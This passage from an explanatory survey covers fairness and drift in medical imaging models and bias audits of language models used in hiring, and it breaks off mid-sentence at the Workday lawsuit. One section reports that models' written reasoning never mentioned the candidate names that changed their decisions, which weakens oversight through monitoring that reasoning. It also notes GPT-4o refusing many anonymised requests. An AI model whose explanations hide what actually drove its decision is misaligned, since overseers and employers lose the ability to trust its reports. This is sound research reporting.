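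The entropy of single predictions can reveal drift in a model that isn't adapting. Wang and colleagues found that entropy rose with the level of corruption and closely tracked the model's loss. Tent makes entropy unreliable as a sign of drift because it lowers entropy whether or not the answers improve, and a fully collapsed model looks perfectly certain. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes an alternative, AETTA, which estimates accuracy from how often the model's predictions change when random parts of the network are switched off.

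*OOD-RL-Bench* found that a detector may separate normal from abnormal inputs well but still be slow to raise an alarm after something goes wrong.

No signal of this kind can show by itself whether a change is harmless. For example, the share of patients flagged by the screening model from the specialist clinic could drop from 32% to 21.2% because the share who are ill fell from 20% to 2%, while the model works as well as before. The same drop could occur if 20% were still ill but the model now caught 26% of them instead of 80%. Distinguishing the two cases requires the patients' true diagnoses.

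Those diagnoses accumulate slowly. In the general practice, 20 of every 1,000 patients are ill, and the model should miss 4 of them. If its sensitivity fell to 70%, it would miss 6, a difference that chance often produces. After 10,000 patients, it would have missed 60 instead of 40, which is unlikely to be due to chance. But a practice that screens 100 people a week needs almost two years to reach 10,000 patients, plus any wait for confirmed diagnoses.

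If the practice sends only flagged patients for a confirmatory test, the missed cases may never reach its records. To find them, it would have to test some of the people the model cleared. About 4 in 788 of those people are ill, so it would take roughly 200 tests to find one missed case.

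## Does a model made fair in one place stay fair in another?

Developers can usually close a fairness gap on data from the hospitals that supplied the training images. The gap may reopen at other hospitals, and results from the original hospitals are often a poor predictor of whether it will.

The main evidence comes from chest X-rays. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of 357,167 images from Boston. For each combination of four diagnostic tasks and four ways of grouping patients (by age, race, sex, and sex with race), they tried six training algorithms, each with twelve settings and three random seeds per setting. They then tested the models on five other collections from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

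The six algorithms were ordinary training, equal sampling of the groups, Group DRO, a running average of the model's weights, DANN, and C-DANN. Here DANN learned features that hide the patient's group rather than the hospital, and C-DANN did the same separately within each diagnosis.

Yang and colleagues measured fairness by the error most likely to leave an ill person untreated. For fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart, that is a false negative. For the fourth task, recognising X-rays with nothing wrong, it is a false positive, in which the model clears someone who is ill.

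After ordinary training, gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points on the Boston images. For enlarged hearts, the false negative rate differed by 20 points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Group DRO and DANN could close that gap while keeping AUROC similar.

On the other five collections, accuracy roughly followed the straight-line pattern. In all 16 combinations of task and patient grouping, models with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher one elsewhere. Fairness carried over far less consistently. In five combinations, models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more the correlation between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but below 0.5. The correlation ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs by age to −0.50 for collapsed lungs by sex and race.

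In half of the combinations, a model's fairness on the developer's own data was a reasonable guide to its fairness elsewhere. But a developer with only that data can't tell which half a new case belongs to. Only one of the five external collections recorded race, so the eight combinations that involve race rest on a single comparison, between Boston and Stanford.

Earlier work had found similar failures outside radiology. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a skin-condition classifier on 12,024 American cases. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 points on other American cases but 12.86 points on cases from Colombia.

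They also trained a model to predict long stays in general intensive care units and tested it in the cardiac units of the same hospital. The age gap was about 7 points in both, but its size doesn't show that patients aged 45–64 were among the worse served in the general units and among the better served in the cardiac ones.

Pretraining on X-rays paired with written reports hasn't removed the differences between patient groups either. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, found larger performance gaps between age groups than between sexes or races in six such models.

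### How a new gap appears

Yang and colleagues split the gap in a new place into three parts:

new gap = old gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

One of their examples is a model trained on the Stanford images to recognise X-rays with nothing wrong. At Stanford, the rate at which it wrongly cleared patients was 0.1 points lower for women than for men, which was not a significant difference. On the Boston images, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women, after rising by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. (These rises imply a gap of 3.0 points, and the discrepancy may be due to rounding.)

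This model had ordinary training with no bias correction, so the example shows only that its fair result didn't last. The formula shows that women's error rate rose more, but not why.

A change in the mix of cases can be enough to create a gap between groups. Suppose a model catches 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones, regardless of the patient's group. In its original hospital, half of the ill patients in each group have severe cases, so the model catches 77.5% of cases in both groups. In a new hospital, only 20% of one group's cases are severe, perhaps because those patients come in earlier, while the other group's mix is unchanged. The model now catches 67% of cases in the first group and 77.5% in the other, a gap of 10.5 points, although it still treats similar patients alike.

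Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Even the best possible model usually performs differently across groups whose data differ, so unequal performance isn't proof of a flawed model. They suggest reweighting the test patients so that the groups match on the factor that differs. In the example, matching on severity would bring the gap back to zero, but only if someone knows that severity is the factor and records it.

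In practice, several things change at once. Schrouff and colleagues found that their American and Colombian cases differed in the patients' ages, the frequency of some conditions and the photographs. Correcting for any one of these differences would have left the others in place.

### Why the criteria conflict

In the X-ray study, the models with smaller gaps in error rates between groups had larger gaps in calibration, even in Boston, when recognising healthy X-rays. The correlation between the two gaps was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex, −0.64 for race and −0.45 for sex and race combined. With such a model, the same score can mean a different risk for a man than for a woman.

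Better engineering can't fully remove this conflict, because it follows from arithmetic. Suppose a hospital wants a model with a precision (the share of alarms that are correct) of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in each of two groups. In group A, 50% of people are ill, and in group B, 20% are.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 500 | 200 |
| Missed cases (20% of the ill) | 100 | 40 |
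| Correct alarms | 400 | 160 |
| False alarms (one for every four correct) | 100 | 40 |
| Healthy | 500 | 800 |
| Share of healthy people flagged | 20% | 5% |

Nobody chose the last row. Once the hospital has fixed the precision and the false negative rate, the prevalence p determines the false positive rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − false negative rate)

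With the hospital's two targets, the false alarm rate is 0.2 × p/(1 − p), or 20% for group A and 5% for group B, so a healthy person in group A is four times as likely to get a false alarm. If the hospital set the false alarm rate at 20% for both groups, group B would have 160 false alarms and its precision would fall to 50%. All three quantities can be equal across the groups only if both groups are equally often ill or the model raises no false alarms.

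Whether a model stays fair in a new place also depends on the fairness criterion. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, consider label shift that affects groups differently, as when a disease spreads in only one of them. They prove that equal error rates then carry over exactly, while equal precision and demographic parity generally don't.

The screening model from the specialist clinic meets all three criteria if 20% of each group is ill. If 50% of one group is ill at the next site, the error rates stay at 20%, but the model flags 50% of that group instead of 32%, and 80% of those it flags in that group are ill instead of 50%.

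Equal error rates are therefore the safer choice when only prevalence is likely to change. Yang and colleagues measured error rates and still saw gaps between groups return, because the images also differed between their collections. Where the law requires demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating each group's new prevalence from unlabelled data and resetting that group's threshold. They have tested this only on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

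### Levelling down

Suppose a screening model catches 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another. A developer can close the gap by improving the model for the second group or by making it miss more cancers in the first. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call the second approach levelling down. With 100 cancers in each group, levelling down misses ten more cancers and benefits no one. A fairness measure based only on the gap rates both approaches as perfectly fair.

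They object to making a model worse for one group when this does nothing to help the other. They propose setting a minimum rate instead. If the model must catch at least 85% of cancers in every group, the developer has to improve the rate for any group below 85% and has no reason to change it for a group already above. This improvement usually has a downside, because lowering the threshold to catch more cancers also causes more false alarms. Someone also has to choose the minimum, a decision developers can avoid when the rule only requires equal rates.

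Levelling down occurs in practice. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) tested threshold optimisation, which adjusts a finished model's cut-off scores to meet a fairness constraint. The method met its constraint mainly by lowering performance for every group by a similar amount. This is partly because equalised odds requires the same error rates for every group, and those rates can't be better than the model can achieve for the group it serves least well. An audit could therefore correctly report that the gap between groups had narrowed, even though the model had become worse for everyone.

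Something similar happened in a system already in use at Meta. To comply with a legal settlement, the company changed how it delivers adverts so that the people who saw them would more closely match the people eligible to see them. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved results on the settlement's own measures. But it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw adverts for opportunities such as jobs. The settlement had no rule against reducing the total number of people reached.

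### Should a model be able to tell who the patient is?

Networks trained only to diagnose disease also learn information about the patient's age, sex and race. Yang and colleagues measured this by freezing a trained network and training a simple classifier to predict each attribute from its features. The better that classifier did, the larger the network's fairness gap tended to be in Boston. For example, the correlation was 0.82 for the age gap in identifying healthy X-rays and 0.59 for the sex gap in identifying collapsed lungs.

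They then compared eight rules for choosing among models of adequate accuracy using only the home data. They tested each choice in 42 settings, each a combination of external collection, task and patient grouping. The benchmark was again an oracle, which picked the fairest model from the external results. Choosing the model whose features revealed least about the patient's group led to smaller gaps elsewhere than choosing the model with the smallest gap at home. Of the six algorithms, DANN came closest to the oracle on average.

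The direction of this result is credible, but the reported p-values, around 10⁻⁹⁴ and 10⁻¹¹⁷, make it look more certain than it is. The researchers' test can't give a p-value below about 6 × 10⁻²⁵ when it compares 42 results with 42 others. They seem to have applied it to 1,000 random redraws of the same results, and more redraws would have made the p-values even smaller.

The advice also seems to clash with a proof by Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*. The proof shows that removing group information can't improve a model if the test data come from the training distribution. An ideally trained model already ignores the information if it doesn't help predict the disease, and removing it lowers accuracy if it does. In their experiments on medical images, removing it never improved accuracy when training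 and test data matched.

A link between group and disease in the training data may not hold at a new hospital. Jones and colleagues simulated this by adding bias to the training data and testing on unaltered images, across 660 training runs. Removing group information from the model helped the disadvantaged group when both the disease looked different in that group's training images and the group was easy to recognise from the image. It helped little when the bias was in prevalence or labelling. When the group was hard to recognise, removal lowered accuracy for both groups, probably because the features that identify the group overlap with those that identify the disease.

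Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, show that removing group information can create a gap between groups. They compared hiding group membership overall, as DANN tries to do, with hiding it only within each label, as C-DANN does. In the tests below, they removed half of the positive cases from one group, so prevalence differed sharply. The calibration gap is the difference between groups in how far the average predicted risk is from the true frequency.

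| Data and method | Error-rate gap | Calibration gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch tabular records, ordinary training | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| Group hidden overall | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| Group hidden within each label | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| X-rays, fluid in the lungs, ordinary training | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Group hidden overall | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Group hidden within each label | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
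| X-rays, enlarged heart, ordinary training | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Group hidden overall | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Group hidden within each label | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.84 |

The Dutch records show the problem that unequal label shares cause for DANN. Hiding the group widened the error-rate gap in four of the seven datasets and narrowed it in the other three.

Both X-ray tasks were among the three, so the study doesn't overturn Yang and colleagues' advice in the field where they gave it. Removal was incomplete in those two tasks, where a classifier could still recover the patient's group with an AUROC of about 0.6, down from 0.98. Parikh and colleagues suspect that partial removal also explains earlier successes, because it discourages shortcuts while leaving useful information in place. They recommend encoding no more about the group than accurate prediction needs. This is close to choosing the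 least revealing of several accurate models, and it doesn't require a model that reveals nothing.

The two studies still disagree about which version to use. Parikh and colleagues see no reason to prefer hiding the group overall, and they prove that hiding it within each label keeps its guarantee when only prevalence changes. Their experiments changed only prevalence and did not test a new hospital. But DANN, which hides the group overall, had the smallest average gap when Yang and colleagues tested models on five new collections, in which everything could change.

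Hiding the group within each label creates a problem when ill patients in one group tend to be sicker than those in the other, because the method then has to give mild cases in one group the same features as severe cases in the other. "Fair" features also don't necessarily stay fair when developers reuse them for another purpose. *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning* (2024) found that on tasks weakly related to the original one, such features could violate demographic parity more than uncorrected features.

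### Are fairness and robustness one problem?

If spurious correlations and group imbalance were equivalent problems, a method that solved one would solve the other. *When Are Learning Biases Equivalent* makes the strongest version of the claim that they are. It defines bias as the information that a model's predictions carry about an attribute, such as a patient's sex or a photograph's background, once the true label is known. From this it derives that, when labels are equally common, a spurious correlation of strength α should do as much harm as a group imbalance of (1 + α)/(1 − α) to 1.

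In the cow and camel photographs, α is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the formula gives 19 to 1, which is just the ratio of cows on grass to camels on grass (475 to 25). The formula describes one dataset in two ways and doesn't link two different problems. The experiments are no more convincing. The paper reports that worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on a dataset about income differed by only 3.7 points, but its own baseline results for ordinary training are 47.2% and 71.2%, a gap of 24 points.

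Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove a narrower claim that holds up better, which is that a model with equal error rates for both sexes is robust to any change in the link between sex and disease. Suppose a model misses pneumonia in 10% of the men and 30% of the women who have it. It misses 12% of all cases in a hospital where 90% of pneumonia patients are men, and 28% in one where 10% are. A model that misses 20% of cases in each sex misses 20% overall, whatever the mix of patients. The same holds for false alarms among healthy patients.

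One study built a training set from the Stanford X-rays in which 90% of pneumonia patients were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. An ordinary network learned to use sex as a shortcut. It had the highest AUROC on data with the same mix, but lost accuracy quickly as the link between sex and diagnosis weakened or reversed. A method designed for robustness did worse than the ordinary network on the original mix and better on the mixes furthest from it. It also came closer to equal error rates than a method that aimed for them directly. That method had to split each small batch of training images by diagnosis, which left too few to compare.

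The proof assumes that the distribution of images stays the same within each of four groups (ill men, ill women, healthy men and healthy women) and that only the groups' proportions change. Makar and D'Amour met this condition by resampling one collection. Real hospitals also differ in their scanners, their patients' other illnesses and the severity of cases, and any of these can change the error rate for one sex more than for the other. The link between fairness and robustness also depends on the fairness criterion, since demographic parity conflicts with this kind of robustness wherever one sex has the disease more often.

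## Do bias reductions in language models survive realistic use?

Employers now use language models to screen job applications, and much of the evidence that these models treat candidates fairly comes from short, artificial tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such tests can mislead. Models that treated Black and white candidates almost equally in a simple test favoured Black candidates by up to 12 percentage points when the prompt described a real company or required a selective choice. Both prompts included an instruction not to discriminate.

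### How a paired audit works

Economists developed the paired audit to study human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs, giving some a name common among white Americans and others a name common among Black Americans. CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found that the callback rate was 1.6 percentage points higher for white-sounding names.

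Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, wrote pairs of candidate profiles that differed only in the name and asked language models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, judged 24,024 pairs. It accepted only the candidate with the white-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the candidate with the Black-sounding name in 443. In the rest, it gave both candidates the same answer.

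gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

McNemar's test, which checks whether a difference could be due to chance, uses only the pairs with different answers. Its statistic is (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c), where b and c are the numbers of pairs that differ in each direction. Here it is 509² / 1,396, or about 186, which is above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level.

Unlike the fairness criteria that compare error rates, a paired audit doesn't require data on which candidates would have been good employees. That makes it easy to run, but it measures only whether changing the name changes the model's answer, so a model could pass and still assess candidates poorly.

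Developers and employers have three main ways to reduce a gap. *Alignment training* further trains a model that has already learned from large amounts of text, usually by rewarding answers that people prefer. An *anti-bias prompt* is an instruction, added to each request, to ignore race, sex and similar characteristics. *Activation editing* changes the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Anyone can write a prompt, but the other two require control of the model itself.

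### When anti-bias prompts stop working

Karvonen and Marks started from two earlier studies in which anti-bias prompts had worked. One used short invented scenarios and the other used real CVs, from which they kept 111 from information technology. They tried four prompts:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a longer warning about legal consequences, which forbids favouring disadvantaged groups as well as harming them
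- a request to check the assessment for hidden assumptions
- several paragraphs on equal opportunity, which also warn against favouring any group

In the simple setting, race gaps were close to zero in the commercial models and under 2 points in four *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in the open-weight Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

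These gaps are averages over the four prompts. The difference reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company and prompt. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones or women over men, and the gaps by sex were smaller.

The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of candidates. An employer who tested a model with written reasoning and later told it to be more selective would have been falsely reassured by the test.

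Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gap, so they deleted that language. The gap stayed about the same size, and it also appeared with text from General Motors and Palantir.

Another possible explanation is that the simple test could hardly have detected a bias, because the open-weight models accepted 86–95% of candidates in it, compared with 40–83% in the realistic test. Suppose a model's internal ratings of a group of candidates are spread evenly from 50 to 90, and a Black-sounding name adds 3 points. With a cut-off of 50, the model accepts everyone and there is no gap. With a cut-off of 80, it accepts 25% of candidates with white-sounding names and 32.5% of those with Black-sounding names, a gap of 7.5 percentage points, even though the name affects the rating equally in both cases.

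On this account, the realistic details partly exposed a bias that the anti-bias prompts had never removed. The experiments don't rule out that the details created a new bias instead. Either way, an audit needs to use the acceptance rate the employer will use.

### What the written reasoning left out

Some researchers have proposed monitoring a model's written reasoning to catch unwanted behaviour. Karvonen and Marks checked explanations only from conditions where the decisions showed a significant gap. They used a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o, and found no explanation that mentioned race or gender.

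Claude 4 Sonnet was also tested in a mode with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, which earlier work suggested might make explanations more honest. In this mode, it invited Black and female candidates 10 to 11 points more often than white and male ones. For 63 CVs, the decision changed with the candidate's name and pronoun, and the reasoning never mentioned either.

In one of these pairs, the CV described about 20 years of IT work, mostly in the military. For "Tamika Williams (She/her)", the model judged the experience transferable and recommended an interview "despite some format issues". For "Todd Baker (He/him)", it recommended rejection, citing the dated format and the lack of work at modern technology companies. Each explanation sounds reasonable alone, so a recruiter who read only one would have no reason to suspect bias. In real hiring, there is no matched CV to compare.

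### Editing the activations

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the network. At each layer, a language model represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Earlier research had found that many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space, so that moving along the direction makes the text "more female" or "more male" as far as the later layers are concerned. The method, *affine concept editing*, works as follows at each layer:

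1. Run the model on two sets of texts that differ in the attribute, such as scenarios about women and scenarios about men. Average the activations for each set, which gives r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that entries that vary a lot anyway don't dominate. Rescale the result to length 1. This is the direction u.
3. Measure how far each average lies along u, and take the midpoint b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u).
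4. When the model processes a real CV, move every activation v to that midpoint: v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

The edit applies to race and gender together, at every layer and for every text. Suppose the average activation for women lies at 7 along the gender direction and the average for men at 5. The edit moves every activation to the midpoint, 6, so one at 6.8 moves back by 0.8 and one at 5.3 moves forward by 0.7. The components of the activation at right angles to the gender direction do not change.

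A simpler edit sets the position along u to zero. In this example it would move every activation by 5 to 7 units instead of about 1, far from the values the network normally handles. In early trials this damaged Google's open-weight Gemma-3 models so badly that they no longer gave valid answers.

Karvonen and Marks computed the directions from the invented scenarios and then applied them to real CVs to test whether the edit works on unfamiliar text. The remaining gaps were typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. Other researchers had earlier halved the bias in two small models by erasing race information, but their edit carried over poorly between prompts.

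The edit also worked when the CV contained no name. The researchers added membership of an alumni network from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or from Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Models favoured the candidates from the Black universities, and the edit removed most of the difference even though its directions came from explicit descriptions and names. The universities also differ in prestige, but a direction that encodes race would not be expected to remove a preference based on prestige.

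The table shows the costs. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The acceptance rates cover all candidates together.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted, simple test | Accepted, realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
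| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to correcting bias, but this probably does not fully explain the change in Gemma-3 12B. Even if the race and gender gaps were both 12 points, the study's headline maximum, and the edit raised everyone to the rate of the best-treated group, the average would rise by about 12 points. It rose by 13.5, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient. An employer would need to reset the cut-off afterwards. Neither MMLU nor the acceptance rate shows whether an edited model still picks the better-qualified candidates.

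The largest practical obstacle is that the edit needs access to the model's weights, or at least its activations, so an employer who uses Claude or GPT through the developer's servers can't apply it. The researchers measured the edit only on the four open-weight models. The edit also removes only attributes for which somebody has prepared a direction. The study covered Black and white candidates and men and women, and left out age, disability and other ethnic groups. Its prompts had no detailed job descriptions, which real screening would normally include.

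They also tried to predict bias from a model's internals before it appeared in decisions. Models that showed more race- or gender-related features in a simple test tended to be more biased in the realistic one. But they had few models and many ways to run the analysis, and the same approach gave inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-bias prompts would fail. They present the approach as a lead for further research.

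### Why other audits find smaller gaps

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models from eight developers, using one-word answers and no anti-bias prompt. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that significantly favoured white-sounding names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after a correction for testing many models. The other four showed no significant gap.

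The pattern for sex was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Among OpenAI's models, the race gap was 2.1 points in favour of white-sounding names in 2023, 0.6 points in favour of Black-sounding names in GPT-4o-mini (2024), and not significant in GPT-5.4-mini (2026).

Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training first overcorrected the bias in the training text and later became more accurate. The data fit this explanation, but they include only one model from 2023, and developers changed much more than alignment between releases. The gap also varies within one model family. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names, while its larger Llama-3.3-70B had no significant gap.

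In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four recent open-weight models on CVs written for 14 jobs in India. They put 400 first names associated with five American racial and ethnic groups on the same CVs and asked the models to score each one from 0 to 100. Three models showed no significant differences between groups, while the fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29. For example, its median score for one surgeon's CV was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

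| | Karvonen and Marks | Gao and colleagues | Roy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the prompt said about the job | Company culture, location, sometimes a demand for the top 10% | Company, job title, location and date | A job description with listed requirements |
| Answer requested | Yes or no, with or without reasoning | Yes or no | Score from 0 to 100 |
| Race gap | Up to 12 points, favouring Black candidates | 2.1 points favouring white names in one model, up to 3.0 favouring Black names in later ones | None significant in three of four models |

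Three differences in design could account for much of the disagreement. One is how clearly the prompt states the criteria. A candidate's name can more easily influence a judgement of "fits the company's culture" than one of "has three years' experience with databases", and Roy and colleagues connect their result to the clear job descriptions. Nobody has yet varied the clarity of the criteria while keeping the models and CVs the same.

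The number of comparisons also affects how small a gap a study can detect. With 24,024 pairs per model, Gao and colleagues could detect gaps of less than half a point. Roy and colleagues used far fewer names and CVs, and warn that the lack of a significant difference doesn't mean a model is neutral.

The third is the form of the answer. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from the CV for each of the 14 jobs and counted the jobs for which the model then judged the CV less favourably.

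| Model | Yes or no | Rating from 1 to 5 | Score from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 5 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 12 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 2 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 14 of 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 |

For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score for a CV fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required skills were removed, but the model still shortlisted the weaker version every time. If its yes-or-no answers don't reflect a change that large, they could also fail to reflect the influence of a name. The small gaps that Gao and colleagues measured may therefore understate the effect of names in a tool that ranks candidates by score.

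A score of 60 doesn't mean the same thing across models. Roy and colleagues found that the cut-off score best matching each model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 to 73. An employer who switched models but kept the old cut-off would change who gets through.

Comparing candidates directly was the least stable format. All four models chose the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it less than half the time when it came first. Given four CVs in all 24 possible orders, the models were most likely to pick the strongest if it came last. These effects are far larger than most of the name gaps, and Roy and colleagues cite another audit in 2026 that reached a similar conclusion for hiring, lending and medical triage. Always listing the white candidate first in a study could make an order effect look like a racial one.

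Averages also hide some erratic individual results. After two qualifications were removed from a CV, GPT-OSS-120B scored it 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", though it had scored 85 under both names before. Other pairs differed by as much in the opposite direction, so the differences cancelled out across the group, but a single candidate could still lose 23 points because of a surname.

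### Evidence from Japan and India

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, repeated the exercise in Japanese. They converted 60 CVs to the standard Japanese format and paired each one with 12 male and 12 female names. Five models then scored the candidates for jobs in finance and healthcare. CVs with women's names scored on average 0.16 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10, and the difference was significant in every model except Llama 3.3 70B. Women also scored higher on fit with Japanese workplace culture, though they hold only about 11% of managerial posts in Japan.

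A prompt in Japanese told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. The overall gap fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which was not a significant change, and the gap in Llama 3.3 70B grew enough to become significant. The researchers tested only one wording and accept that another might work better. The CVs were American ones that Claude had translated and reformatted, so the careers in them weren't typically Japanese.

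Replacing each name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the effect. This was almost inevitable, because the names were the only difference between the male and female prompts. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests with a placeholder, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter.

Removing the name is still the most accessible remedy for an employer who can't edit the model, and it worked far better than the instruction. But CVs contain other clues. Hoffstedde and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which hobbies and languages were enough to bring back bias in anonymised CVs, and alumni networks had the same effect in Karvonen and Marks.

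The evidence on caste in India is mixed. Roy and colleagues compared surnames from the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects because of historical discrimination, with other surnames. They found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting. They also cite two 2025 studies. In one, models shortlisted candidates with dominant-caste names more often. The other found no significant effect of caste, gender or region in interview transcripts.

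### Bias that a name test doesn't measure

A model can treat two names equally when choosing between candidates and still associate one group with lower status. Roy and colleagues found no significant caste gap when their four models scored CVs. But when they asked the same models to invent names for people in various occupations, surnames from the protected castes and tribes made up 8–11% of the results, compared with about 29% of India's population. Almost none of the invented orthopaedic surgeons were women, while over 90% of the gynaecologists were.

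Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar split in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They adapted a method that psychologists use to study people who reject prejudice when asked about it directly. They had models pair names or groups with lists of words, and the pairings followed common stereotypes of race, gender, religion and health.

Dialect can also signal race, even when a text doesn't include a name. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models texts with the same meaning in African American English and standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, more often convicted them and sentenced them to death. Training on human feedback made the models' explicit statements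 about Black people more positive but did not remove their prejudice against the dialect.

This could be compatible with the audits in which newer models favour Black-sounding names. Alignment training may change how a model responds to obvious signs of race, such as a name, but not to subtler ones. If so, a name-based audit would test the cue that developers have worked on most. The direction of bias can also depend on the question. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), models from 2023 and 2024 were more likely to hire women than men with the same CV, but most of them offered the women less pay. The pay gap was under 3 cents per dollar overall, and asking the models to be fair or to give reasons didn't consistently close it.

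### What the Workday case disputes

None of these studies of language models observed real hiring. The researchers invented the candidates or changed their names, and no employer acted on the models' answers. The experiments by Bertrand and Mullainathan and by Kline and colleagues used real vacancies, but they measured how employers responded to applications and did not isolate the effect of any software. The most prominent dispute about real applicants is a lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California.

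Workday sells software that companies use to manage recruitment. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023 after companies using the software rejected more than 100 of his applications, some within hours. The suit now alleges discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. It concerns three features: one compares the skills in a CV with those in the job advert, another rates how well an application fits the vacancy, and the third searches for earlier applicants to suggest to recruiters.

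In 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the rest continue. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed people over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In June 2026 she mostly refused to remove newer claims under California law. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* describes one of these claims, that the software filters people out through indirect signs such as employment gaps, which can reflect illness or disability. ITPro also reports that the case will go ahead as a class action, but the judge hasn't yet decided that.

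The applicants asked for class status in September 2026. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, their experts report that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and those of women by more than 15. They also argue that many rejections came at night or at weekends, which suggests that no person had reviewed the application.

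A difference of 18 standard deviations is almost certainly not due to chance, but the gap itself could be small or large. If 20% of applicants pass the screening, 18 standard deviations correspond to a gap of about 1 percentage point with a million applicants in each group, and about 10 points with 10,000 in each group. The figure by itself also doesn't show what caused the gap, since the groups may have applied for different jobs or had different qualifications. A paired audit controls for these differences, but it uses invented applicants.

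Workday replied on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its main arguments:

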